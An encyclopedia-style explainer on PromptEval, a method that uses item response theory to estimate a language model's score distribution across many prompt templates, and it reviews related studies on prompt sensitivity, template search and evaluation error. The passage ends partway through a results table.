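# PromptEval: estimating a language model's performance across many prompt templates

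## Why score a language model on many prompt templates instead of one?

PromptEval is a statistical method for estimating how a large language model's benchmark score varies with the wording and layout of its prompts. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Evaluators usually use one prompt template for every question and publish a single accuracy figure. With PromptEval, the user chooses a pool of templates. The method runs the model on a small share of the possible template-question pairs, then estimates the score each template would get on the whole benchmark.

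Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, posted as a preprint in May 2024 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Felipe Maia Polo, a statistician at the University of Michigan, led the nine authors, several of them from IBM Research. PromptEval is unrelated to two similarly named datasets, *PROMPTEVALS*, by Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), and CodePromptEval, from *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024).

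### Templates and the table of answers

Suppose a benchmark contains the question of which planet has the shortest year, with four options. An evaluator could send it to the model like this:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

or like this:

```
QUESTION - Which planet has the shortest year?
(1) Venus  (2) Mercury  (3) Mars  (4) Earth
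ANSWER -
```

The task and the right answer, Mercury, stay the same, but the prompt template differs. A prompt template is the fixed wording and formatting into which the evaluator inserts each benchmark question before giving it to the model. An evaluation is one run of one question through one template, graded right or wrong. A single-prompt evaluation uses one template for every question. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's score when the template changes but the task does not.

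Now take $I$ templates and $J$ questions. Running every template on every question fills a table with $I$ rows and $J$ columns. The cell $Y_{ij}$ holds 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly through template $i$, and 0 otherwise. The score of template $i$ is the average of its row:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}$$

A single-prompt evaluation fills one row and gives one $S_i$. With five templates the table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

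| Template | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | … | Score $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … | 0.70 |

An evaluator would publish a score of 41% if they happened to pick template 2 and 73% if they picked template 3, for the same model on the same questions.

The performance distribution keeps all five scores. Formally it is a function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the share of templates that score $x$ or less:

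$$F(x) = \frac{\text{number of templates with } S_i \le x}{I}$$

The quantile function $Q$ maps a share of templates to a score, the reverse of $F$. $Q(p)$ is the lowest score $x$ for which $F(x)$ is at least $p$. In order, the five scores are 0.41, 0.61, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.73. Two of the five templates score 0.61 or less, so $F(0.61) = 0.4$, which is below 0.5. Three score 0.64 or less, so $F(0.64) = 0.6$, and the median $Q(0.5)$ is 0.64. The 20% quantile is 0.41, since one template in five scores no higher than that. Five templates are too few to distinguish lower quantiles, so the 5% quantile is also 0.41. In a pool of 100 templates with no ties, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest score.

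### Two studies of prompt sensitivity

Scoring a model on more than one prompt template is useful mainly if the results differ between templates. Polo and colleagues concluded that they do, based on two studies of models from 2023 and earlier.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions, and built a grammar that generates equivalent formats for each task. The grammar could change the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalization of labels and the numbering of options, but not the labels' wording. Each prompt also included one or more solved examples, and they kept the same examples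 in the same order throughout so that the examples could not account for a difference.

For each task, they drew ten formats at random and computed the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Across the models and numbers of solved examples they tried, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. Some spreads were far larger, reaching 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. On one task, which asked for the type of stereotype in a short passage, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Spreads were still wide for larger models and for models with extra training in following instructions.

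Using the same prompt format for every model does not make a comparison fair, because the format may favor one of them. Sclar and colleagues found that performance across formats was only weakly correlated between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, switching to another format put it at least two points behind 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both the original lead and the reversed lead were statistically significant.

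The FormatSpread paper recommends reporting a model's range of performance over plausible prompt formats, but acknowledges that someone building a system around a model needs only one format that works well. FormatSpread is an algorithm that estimates this range with a limited number of evaluations by searching a pool of formats for the best and worst. With 320 formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, and the largest was 56.

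The spread is limited as a summary because it depends only on the best and worst templates, and adding templates can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 sampled formats would widen it by five points or more on about 17% of tasks. Two evaluators with pools of different sizes could therefore report different spreads for the same model, and readers couldn't tell from either figure whether the worst format was an outlier or one of many bad ones.

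In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instruction. They noted that widely used benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench had only one instruction template per task, and that the developers of several prominent models did not disclose which templates they had used. For the main experiment, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks. Ten tasks came from LMentry, which contains simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. The other 15 came from BIG-bench Hard, which contains problems on which models had scored below the average person. An annotator then read the paraphrases and removed the faulty ones, about 10% for LMentry and 16% for BIG-bench Hard.

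The study tested 16 open models on the LMentry tasks and the 11 largest of these on BIG-bench Hard, producing about 6.5 million graded answers. It also included 14 tasks for which other researchers had written paraphrases by hand, and a smaller test of four OpenAI models, bringing the total to 39 tasks and 20 models.

Changing one word in an instruction, from "excludes" to "lacks", lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the closely related Flan-T5-XL's by 46. Paraphrasing also changed how models ranked. The 11-billion-parameter T0pp came first on one BIG-bench Hard task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $W$, which equals 1 when every template ranks the models identically and approaches 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMentry tasks, which indicates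 severe instability, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, which indicates moderate instability. They tested each template on at most 100 questions, so chance alone could reorder models with close scores, but they still found statistically significant differences between instructions on 21 of the 25 tasks.

Their remedy was to summarize many templates at once, with a different summary for each purpose:

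- Maximum performance is the score of the best template. It fits a developer who will build one fixed template into a product and can search for a good one.
- Average performance is the mean over all templates. The authors recommended it to companies and laboratories presenting a new model.
- The combined performance score multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between maximum and average. It is meant for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a general chatbot, where a high peak is worth less if most phrasings fall far below it.

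The five invented scores above have a maximum of 0.73 and an average of 0.618. The gap is 0.112, so the combined score is $0.73 \times 0.888$, or about 0.65. In the real data, the choice of summary could change which model ranked first. On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15.

Later papers disagreed about the size of the effect. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attributed much of it to rigid grading of answers in *Flaw or Artifact?*, but Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) still measured prompt sensitivity in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench*.

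### What the quantiles stand for

The spread, maximum, average and combined score can all be computed from the performance distribution $F$, so anyone who knows $F$ can choose among them afterwards. This is partly why Polo and colleagues estimate the whole distribution. They focus mostly on its quantiles, which are less sensitive to a single odd template than the maximum or the spread.

The PromptEval paper also gives three of the quantiles a practical meaning. The median is the model's typical performance. The 95% quantile is what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. The 5% quantile indicates how the model does for a user who knows nothing about writing prompts, which matters to a company about to release it to the public. Two models with the same median can differ a good deal at the 5% quantile, and a buyer who cannot control how customers phrase their prompts may sensibly prefer the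 model with the higher score there.

These interpretations depend on the pool of templates. The 5% quantile is calculated from the templates the evaluator chose, so it describes unskilled users only to the extent that those templates resemble what such users write.

### The cost of a full table

MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced, is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Its test set has 14,079 questions, so a single-prompt evaluation takes about 14,000 evaluations. With 100 templates the number is

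$$100 \times 14{,}079 = 1{,}407{,}900,$$

or about 1.4 million evaluations for one model. The cost grows in direct proportion to the number of templates, and it comes due again with every new model.

Polo and colleagues ran the full evaluation once, for 15 open models, because they needed true distributions to check their estimates against. The *PromptEval* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists the full results at 21.1 million rows, which matches 1.4 million rows for each of the 15 models. Few evaluators could do this routinely. Mizrahi and colleagues had limited the number of questions per template to keep their study feasible, and they estimated that running their whole suite on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars.

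PromptEval is for evaluators who can fill only a small part of the table. Polo and colleagues assume a budget of, for example, less than 5% of the $I \cdot J$ cells. With 100 templates, a single-prompt evaluation fills 1% of the cells, so this budget allows less than five times as many cells as the usual practice. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of template-question pairs that the evaluator runs. The task is to use only the results for these pairs to compute an estimated distribution $\hat{F}$ and an estimated quantile function $\hat{Q}$ that are close to the $F$ and $Q$ of the complete table.

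Averaging each template's observed scores gives poor estimates when the budget is small. If 200 evaluations are split evenly across 100 templates, each template is tested on two questions, and its average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. One template may also be tested on two easy questions and another on two hard ones. A usable estimate for one template has to draw on the results for the others, so Polo and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing.

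## How does PromptEval fill in the evaluations that were never run?

Pupils often sit different versions of the same exam. Suppose one pupil answers 7 of 10 questions correctly on an easy version and another answers 6 of 10 on a hard one. The raw scores don't show which pupil is better. Item response theory (IRT) models the chance of a right answer using the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. If the versions share some questions, a statistician can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, then predict how each pupil would have done on the questions they never saw. In *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) used this approach to compare people who had taken different forms of a college admission test, and US senators who had never served together, with votes on bills in place of exam answers.

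Polo and colleagues treat prompt templates as the pupils and benchmark questions as the test questions, while keeping the language model fixed. The ability $\theta_i$ measures how well template $i$ works with that language model, and the difficulty $\beta_j$ measures how hard question $j$ is for it. Evaluators have to estimate both again for each language model, since a template that suits one may not suit another.

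In the Rasch model, the simplest IRT model, the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-\beta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 0.5. It is 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, 0.88 when two units higher and 0.27 when one unit lower. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes none of these chances, so the scale needs a reference point, which can be set, for example, by making the abilities sum to zero.

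### Describing templates by their features

The Rasch model has one parameter for each template and one for each question. An MMLU subject has 247 questions on average, so with 100 templates the model has 346 free parameters. The smallest budget in the PromptEval experiments was only 200 evaluations. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates get worse when the table is large and the evaluations are few.

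They therefore let ability and difficulty depend on covariates, which are measured features of a template or question:

$$\theta_i=f_\psi(x_i),\qquad \beta_j=g_\gamma(z_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing template $i$, such as the number of colons it contains or its text embedding (a numerical summary of its meaning produced by another language model), and $z_j$ describes question $j$ in the same way. The functions $f$ and $g$ have adjustable weights, $\psi$ and $\gamma$. They could be neural networks, but all the experiments used linear functions, so $\theta_i=\psi^\top x_i$ is a weighted sum of the template's features.

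Covariates help because templates share them. If colons tend to improve answers, every evaluation that uses a template with colons helps estimate the weight on colons, and that weight then helps estimate the ability of all such templates. An embedding reduced to 25 numbers needs 25 weights, however many templates there are. With 200 evaluations over 100 templates, the Rasch model estimates each template's ability mainly from two answers, whereas all 200 answers help estimate the 25 weights.

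The drawback is that two templates with identical covariates get identical abilities. If one of them has an odd phrase that worsens the language model's performance and the covariates don't capture that phrase, the fitted ability won't reflect its effect.

The Rasch model is a special case of this general form that uses one-hot coding. The vector $x_i$ has one position for each template, with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $z_j$ codes questions in the same way. Each template's weight is then its own ability. The variants that Polo and colleagues tested differed only in how they described templates. All of them used one-hot coding for questions, because question embeddings had brought no improvement in early trials.

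To fit the weights, PromptEval looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable. With $p_{ij}$ for the predicted chance of a right answer, it maximizes

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} \left[Y_{ij}\log p_{ij}+(1-Y_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\right]$$

When $f$ and $g$ are linear, this is ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs are the features of the template and the question, and the outcome is whether the language model answered correctly. In the experiments, a laptop could fit the regression in a few seconds, so nearly all of PromptEval's computation goes into running the language model.

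### The earlier method, tinyBenchmarks

PromptEval's way of combining observed and predicted answers comes from an earlier project with the same lead author. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) wanted to test language models on fewer questions rather than on more templates. They fitted an IRT model to existing full-benchmark results for hundreds of language models, treating the language models as test-takers. This gave them the properties of every question in advance, so a new language model had to answer only about 100 chosen questions. They used those answers to estimate its ability and predict its remaining answers. On MMLU, the best version of the method came within about two percentage points of the true accuracy on average.

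They called their basic estimator performance-IRT, or pIRT. They also tried it on prompt templates in an early test with eight LLaMA models, 15 templates and 750 questions from a language-inference dataset, and the results were promising.

In its basic form, PromptEval has to estimate template abilities and question difficulties from the same few evaluations of one language model. This gives it less information than the tinyBenchmarks method, which starts from question properties learned from many other language models.

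### The algorithm

PromptEval begins by choosing which cells of the table to run. Polo and colleagues use two-way balanced sampling for this. At each step, the algorithm picks a template at random from those with the fewest evaluations so far. From the questions not yet run through that template, it then picks one of those with the fewest evaluations. It repeats this until the budget runs out. With 200 evaluations over 100 templates, each template gets exactly two questions, and the questions also get nearly equal numbers of evaluations. Drawing the cells at random would spread the evaluations less evenly, leaving about 13 templates with none.

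The evaluator runs the language model on these pairs, grades the answers and fits the logistic regression. Each empty cell now has a predicted chance of a right answer, $\hat p_{ij}$. If $n_i$ is the number of questions that the evaluator ran through template $i$, its estimated score is

$$\hat S_i=\frac{n_i}{J}\times(\text{average observed answer})+\left(1-\frac{n_i}{J}\right)\times(\text{average predicted chance})$$

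Polo and colleagues call this estimator X-pIRT, for extended pIRT, because its predictions can use covariates. It keeps the observed results, fills the other cells with predicted probabilities and averages the row.

Take a benchmark of ten questions and a template with a fitted ability of 1. The evaluator ran two questions through it and got one right answer and one wrong. Of the eight unseen questions, four have difficulty 0 and four have difficulty 1:

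| Questions | Number | Value in each cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, answered correctly | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Run, answered wrongly | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Not run, difficulty 0 | 4 | $\sigma(1-0)=0.731$ | 2.92 |
| Not run, difficulty 1 | 4 | $\sigma(1-1)=0.500$ | 2.00 |

The average predicted chance for the unseen questions is 0.616, so the estimate is

$$0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.616\approx0.59$$

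Averaging just the two observed answers would give 0.50. The estimate is higher because, in the fitted model, this template is fairly good and half of the unseen questions are easy for it.

Observed answers make up a fifth of this row, but in practice their share is far smaller. With two evaluations per template on an MMLU subject of 247 questions, they make up 0.8%. The estimated score then consists almost entirely of predictions, so its accuracy depends on how accurate they are.

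Finally, PromptEval sorts the estimated scores to get the estimated performance distribution $\hat F$ and quantile function $\hat Q$, just as sorting the true scores would give $F$ and $Q$.

Logistic regression needs answers graded 0 or 1, but some benchmarks give partial credit. For these, Polo and colleagues suggest a method from tinyBenchmarks that counts every score at or above a threshold as 1 and the rest as 0. The threshold is chosen to keep the overall average about the same. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 turns them into two ones and three zeros, which also average 0.4. The evaluator needs results from other language models to choose the threshold this way.

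### The consistency theorem

Polo and colleagues proved that PromptEval is consistent when $f$ and $g$ are linear, meaning that its estimates approach the truth as the table grows. As the numbers of templates $I$ and questions $J$ both go to infinity,

$$|\hat Q(p)-Q(p)|\to0\quad\text{and}\quad W_1(F,\hat F)\to0\quad\text{in probability}$$

for every quantile level $p$. The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ is the error for the whole distribution. Here it equals the average gap between the sorted true scores and the sorted estimated ones. The theorem has three conditions:

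- The covariates stay within a fixed bound.
- Every template has the same number $m$ of unseen questions, and $m$ grows faster than the logarithm of the number of templates.
- The logistic model with linear covariates correctly describes how right and wrong answers arise, and the fitted weights converge to the true ones.

The proof treats errors in the fitted parameters separately from randomness in the unseen answers. If the fitted weights are close to the true ones and the covariates are bounded, every fitted ability and difficulty is close to its true value. The logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4, so if each ability is off by at most $a$ and each difficulty by at most $b$, each predicted probability is off by at most $(a+b)/4$.

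Luck would remain even if the fit were perfect. A question with a 70% chance of a right answer still ends up as 0 or 1, so a template's true score can differ from the average of its probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of many independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For one template, the chance that luck moves the score by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of $I$ templates is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound:

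$$P(\text{luck moves some score by at least }\varepsilon)\le 2I\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Together, these arguments show that, with high probability, all the estimated scores are close to the true ones at once. If every estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, sorting the scores cannot add large errors, and the proof shows that each estimated quantile is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true quantile. The result for $W_1$ follows because $W_1$ is the average of the quantile errors.

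The bound is useful only for fairly long benchmarks. With 100 templates and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, it is 3.7 for 200 unseen questions and about $4\times10^{-7}$ for 1,000. A bound above 1 gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. For an MMLU subject of average size, the bound is about 1.5, so it doesn't limit the probability that at least one of the 100 scores will be more than ten points from its expected value. Actual errors may be much smaller, since Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound both allow for the worst case.

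### Do the assumptions hold?

The third condition is the strongest, since it assumes that the statistical model is right and that the fit succeeds. In PromptEval's model, a template with a higher ability is more likely to get a correct answer on every question. Real templates may be better on some questions and worse on others. For example, numbering the options (1) to (4) might do no harm when the options are planets but confuse the language model when the options are themselves numbers. A single ability for each template cannot represent this difference. Some of the resulting errors will cancel because a template's score is an average over questions, but they may not cancel completely.

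Maia Polo and colleagues warned in the earlier paper that pIRT deteriorates when its predicted probabilities are inaccurate, and that the resulting bias does not disappear as the number of observed answers grows. Their remedy, gp-IRT, mixes the pIRT estimate with the plain average of the observed answers. The weight on the plain average is

$$\lambda=\frac{b^2}{\sigma^2/n+b^2}$$

where $b$ is the estimated bias of the IRT model, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer (not the logistic function) and $n$ is the number of observed answers. X-pIRT does not include this correction, and at small budgets it would change little. With a bias of five points and a variance of 0.25, the plain average would get half the weight at 100 observed answers but only 2% at two.

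Some evidence suggests that the Rasch model suits language-model data, but it comes from treating language models, not templates, as the test-takers. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reports a good fit when each language model has a single ability across all the paper's datasets. Two IRT models with more parameters per question did no better, though probably because there were too few test-takers to estimate the extra parameters. These results only weakly support the assumption that a good template is good on every question.

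The theorem also does not fully cover the variants that Polo and colleagues tested. It assumes that the fitted weights converge, which they support by citing standard results for logistic regression with a fixed number of covariates. But one-hot coding adds a covariate for every question, so the number grows with the benchmark. For the Rasch model, Chen and colleagues proved convergence when rows and columns both increase, and their result controls the largest error in any ability or difficulty, as the PromptEval proof requires. However, the number of observed answers in every row and column must grow faster than the logarithm of the table's longer side, so keeping two answers per template as the table grows would not be enough.

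The fit has a related problem when a template's observed answers are all correct or all wrong. If they are all correct, raising the template's ability always makes them more probable, so no finite ability fits best. If they are all wrong, lowering it has the same effect. This problem would be common at small budgets. If each answer has a 70% chance of being correct, 58% of templates with two observed answers will have two identical results.

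Describing templates by covariates avoids this problem for templates but not for questions, which still have one parameter each. With 200 evaluations on an MMLU subject of 247 questions, balanced sampling runs each question at most once. Setting a question's difficulty to positive or negative infinity then fits its one observed answer perfectly, whatever the template's ability. Because no two templates share a question, the data can't show whether a correct answer came from a good template or an easy question.

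Maximum likelihood therefore cannot produce usable estimates in this case without an addition such as a penalty on large parameters or the limit on their size that Chen and colleagues recommend. The formula in the PromptEval paper has neither, so the finite estimates at this budget must depend on a further choice in the software, which can affect the quantiles. A strong penalty pulls the abilities together, which tends to raise the estimated 5% quantile and lower the 95% one. With a weak penalty, two lucky answers can put a mediocre template near the top.

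Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem applies only as the table grows without limit. It gives no rate of convergence and no error bars, so a user with an estimated 5% quantile of 0.52 cannot tell from PromptEval's output whether the true value might be 0.45. Chen and colleagues do give confidence intervals for the abilities and difficulties in a Rasch model, and these were accurate in simulations with at least 100 observed answers per row.

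*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides error bars for a different quantity, the performance reported after a developer searches for a good prompt. Its method, SIREN, takes the shortlist left by the search and a separate set of questions, which it repeatedly splits in two. It uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to measure performance. It then randomly reweights the questions to see how much the result varies. The resulting confidence intervals apply to this way of selecting from a shortlist, not to the quantiles of a fixed pool of templates. A PromptEval user could rerun PromptEval with fresh samples of template-question pairs and compare the estimates, but each repetition would use another full evaluation budget.

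## How accurate are the estimates, and for what uses?

Polo and colleagues measured PromptEval's error by giving it the answers from 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells of a complete table and comparing the estimated distribution with the true one. They used their own full MMLU results and the BIG-bench Hard and LMentry results that Mizrahi and colleagues had released.

| Benchmark | Language models | Tasks | Templates per task | Questions per task |
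|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 57 | 100 | 247 on average |
| BIG-bench Hard | 11 | 15 | 136–188 | 100 |
| LMentry | 16 | 10 | 226–259 | 26–100 |

Each language model had a separate table for each task, or for each subject in MMLU. A budget of 200 therefore means 200 evaluations of one model on one task or subject. On average, this is 0.88% of the table for MMLU and 1.15% for BIG-bench Hard. Polo and colleagues repeated every test with five random seeds, each giving a different selection of cells, and averaged the errors over tasks, models and seeds.

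They measured the error for the whole distribution with the Wasserstein-1 distance. Suppose a pool has three templates:

| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Estimated score | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Sorted from lowest to highest, the true scores are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and the estimates are 0.55, 0.62 and 0.66. The gaps are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04, and the distance is their average, about 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. Sorting discards which template got which score. Estimates of 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.50 for C would have a distance of zero, although they reverse the best and worst templates. A small distance therefore doesn't mean that PromptEval can identify the best template.

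Polo and colleagues also measured the error at single quantiles, including the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

### Four variants and their results

Polo and colleagues tested four variants of PromptEval:

- The Rasch variant uses no features and gives each template its own ability.
- The discrete variant counts visible features such as line breaks, colons, dashes and capitalized words. For MMLU, the features came from the grammar that had generated the templates.
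- The pre-trained variant uses text embeddings from an existing language model, reduced to 25 numbers.
- The fine-tuned variant uses embeddings from BERT, an older language model, after extra training to predict which answers would be right. The training data were the full results of half of the evaluated models, and the test used the other half.

The averaging baseline scored each template by its plain average on the questions it was run on. It used the same balanced sampling as PromptEval.

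All four variants generally had much smaller distribution errors than the baseline, and the three with template features did best overall. With those three, 200 evaluations were enough to estimate central quantiles such as the median accurately. Extreme quantiles, such as the 5% quantile meant to describe users with no skill at writing prompts, usually needed more. In their NeurIPS slides, Polo and colleagues described the method as "less precise but much cheaper" than a full evaluation.

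The pre-trained embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks, while the discrete features did poorly on LMentry. Part of the reason may be that the LMentry templates are paraphrases, and counting punctuation misses differences in wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because the BIG-bench Hard templates are paraphrases too.

Fine-tuning improved the estimates somewhat further, for example at the extreme quantiles of MMLU with small evaluation budgets. Training took 70 GPU-hours, and finding good settings took about 350 more. Fine-tuning also required complete tables of results for other models. Polo and colleagues expect that most users would be better off with pre-trained embeddings and a moderate number of evaluations.

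With only a fifth of the templates, PromptEval still beat the baseline, but by a smaller margin. A budget of 200 gives each template ten answers when there are 20 templates, instead of two when there are 100, so plain averages become more reliable. PromptEval's errors were also larger on the MMLU subjects with the most questions, and the paper recommends a larger budget for those subjects.

### What "two single-prompt evaluations" means

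According to the abstract of the PromptEval paper, accurate quantile estimates on MMLU take the equivalent of two single-prompt evaluations. The conclusion gives a range of two to four for several benchmarks. The number of individual evaluations this requires depends on the length of the benchmark. Two single-prompt evaluations amount to 28,158 individual evaluations on all of MMLU, or about 494 per subject, but only 200 on a BIG-bench Hard task with 100 questions. On an LMentry task with 26 questions, the smallest budget in the experiments, 200 evaluations, equals nearly eight single-prompt evaluations.

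Polo and colleagues also report that, in most cases, PromptEval can estimate central quantiles with less than a hundredth of the evaluations needed to run every template on every question. An evaluator who now uses one template would usually have to run more evaluations with PromptEval, but would get an estimate of the distribution of performance across templates.

### How strong is the baseline?

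Averaging is a weak competitor at small budgets. Suppose all 100 templates have a true score of 0.70, so that the choice of template makes no difference. With two independent answers per template, about 9 templates will average 0, 42 will average 0.5 and 49 will average 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance from the truth is then

$$0.09\times0.70+0.42\times0.20+0.49\times0.30\approx0.29,$$

or 29 points. The baseline would put the 5% quantile at 0 and the 95% quantile at 1, purely because of chance. On LMentry, 200 evaluations cannot even reach all of the 226 to 259 templates, and a template with no answers has no average.

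A simple alternative is to average all 200 answers and give every template that score. In the example, this guess would typically be off by less than three points. If the true scores instead ran evenly from 0.65 to 0.75, a range of ten points, which is about the average spread within an MMLU subject, the expected distance would still be only about 3.5 points, even though the guess contains no information about any individual template.

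Polo and colleagues did not compare PromptEval with a constant guess, which ignores differences between templates. Such a guess could also beat the averages by a wide margin, so PromptEval's wide margin doesn't show that it detects those differences. The extreme quantiles are a better test. Even with the mean exactly right, the constant guess would miss the 5% quantile in this example by about 4.5 points. PromptEval would need a smaller error to be useful there, and its estimates are least accurate at the extreme quantiles.

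### Estimating the effect of a judge's prompt

Prompt templates also matter when one language model grades another's answers (LLM-as-a-judge). Polo and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They had ChatGPT write 10,000 variations of the judge's prompt and kept 100 that were not too similar. They did not vary the prompts for the four models being evaluated.

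For each language model, PromptEval used 1,600 of the 80,500 possible gradings, about 2%. To fit PromptEval's statistical model, the researchers converted AlpacaEval's partial-credit grades to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, but they compared the estimates with the original grades. PromptEval again had a much smaller Wasserstein-1 error than averaging. Averaging did better here than in the smallest MMLU tests because each template had 16 gradings instead of two.

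The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the judge templates. Some templates led the judge to grade all four models more generously, but that alone would not change their order, so the templates must also have favored some models over others. Polo and colleagues chose models of similar ability, and models that differ more would probably change places less often. But when models are close in ability, a ranking from a single judge template is weak evidence of which is better.

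### Finding the best template

Chengshuai Shi and colleagues had treated the search for the best template as a bandit problem, which is like finding the best of several slot machines with a limited number of coins. Their method, TRIPLE-GSE, divides a limited number of evaluations into rounds. It uses the templates' features to predict their performance and eliminates weak candidates, which leaves more evaluations for the rest.

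Polo and colleagues kept the elimination procedure but used PromptEval's model to estimate the scores. They measured regret, the true score of the best template minus that of the chosen one. If the best template scores 0.73 and the developer chooses one that scores 0.70, the regret is 0.03. PromptEval had lower regret than TRIPLE-GSE on all three benchmarks with each type of template feature. This is better evidence that PromptEval learns something about individual templates than the distribution errors are, because guessing the same score for every template would give no basis for choosing between them.

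Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, 2024) also used bandit methods. Their algorithm UCB-E gives each template an optimistic score, which is its average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as evaluations accumulate. It always evaluates the template with the highest score next. A second version, UCB-E-LRF, also predicts the missing answers by approximating the table as a product of two much smaller ones. The algorithms could identify the best option with 5–15% of the usual evaluations. They evaluate poor templates only a few times, so they are better suited to finding the best template than to estimating the 5% quantile.

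Choosing between templates can be harder than choosing between language models because the scores are often closer. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by adding up $1/\text{gap}^2$ over all options, where the gap is the difference between an option's score and the best score. The total was 966 for 154 language models on AlpacaEval and 107,445 for 205 templates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

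When the leading templates are close, a different sample of questions can produce a different winner. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 templates with three open models on GSM8K and MMLU. The researchers drew five random subsets of questions at each size and ran all 20 templates on each one. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the rankings from different subsets of 200 questions had an average correlation of 0.86, yet the five subsets produced four different winners. For Mistral-7B, all five winners were different.

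These tests used 200 answers per template, far more than the 2 to 16 that PromptEval had for each MMLU template. PromptEval can combine information across templates, but it probably still cannot reliably identify the single best one. Missing the best template may matter little, since Du and colleagues found that the instability arose mainly among templates with similar scores.

They also tried choosing the template with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the template's average score minus a penalty for varying between subsets. Compared with choosing the highest average, this improved accuracy on held-out subsets in 6 of the 18 combinations of model, task and subset size, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 8, so the evidence for using the penalty is weak.

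### Why the winner's score is too high

Even when the template with the highest measured score is a good one, that score tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. A measured score combines true accuracy with luck, and the top-scoring template has probably had good luck.

Zhang and colleagues simulated choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates that all had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, on tests of 500 questions. The highest score overstated true accuracy by 1.5 points with 3 candidates, 3.1 points with 10 and 4.0 points with 50. When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good one had 3, the first scored higher in 94% of the simulations. Picking the highest of 100 PromptEval estimates creates the same problem. Testing the chosen template on questions not used to choose it corrects this.

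Zhang and colleagues also compared SIREN, their method for reporting performance after a prompt search, with their own implementation of PromptEval's Rasch variant. They used mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The prompt-search tool DSPy had produced a shortlist of six candidates for each of 11 open models. The table shows the average difference across models, in percentage points, between PromptEval's highest estimated score and a reference value. The columns show how many tokens (small units of text) DSPy could use in its search.

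| Share of cells observed | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 3 million | 6.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.37 | −8.75 | −8.15 | −8.29 |
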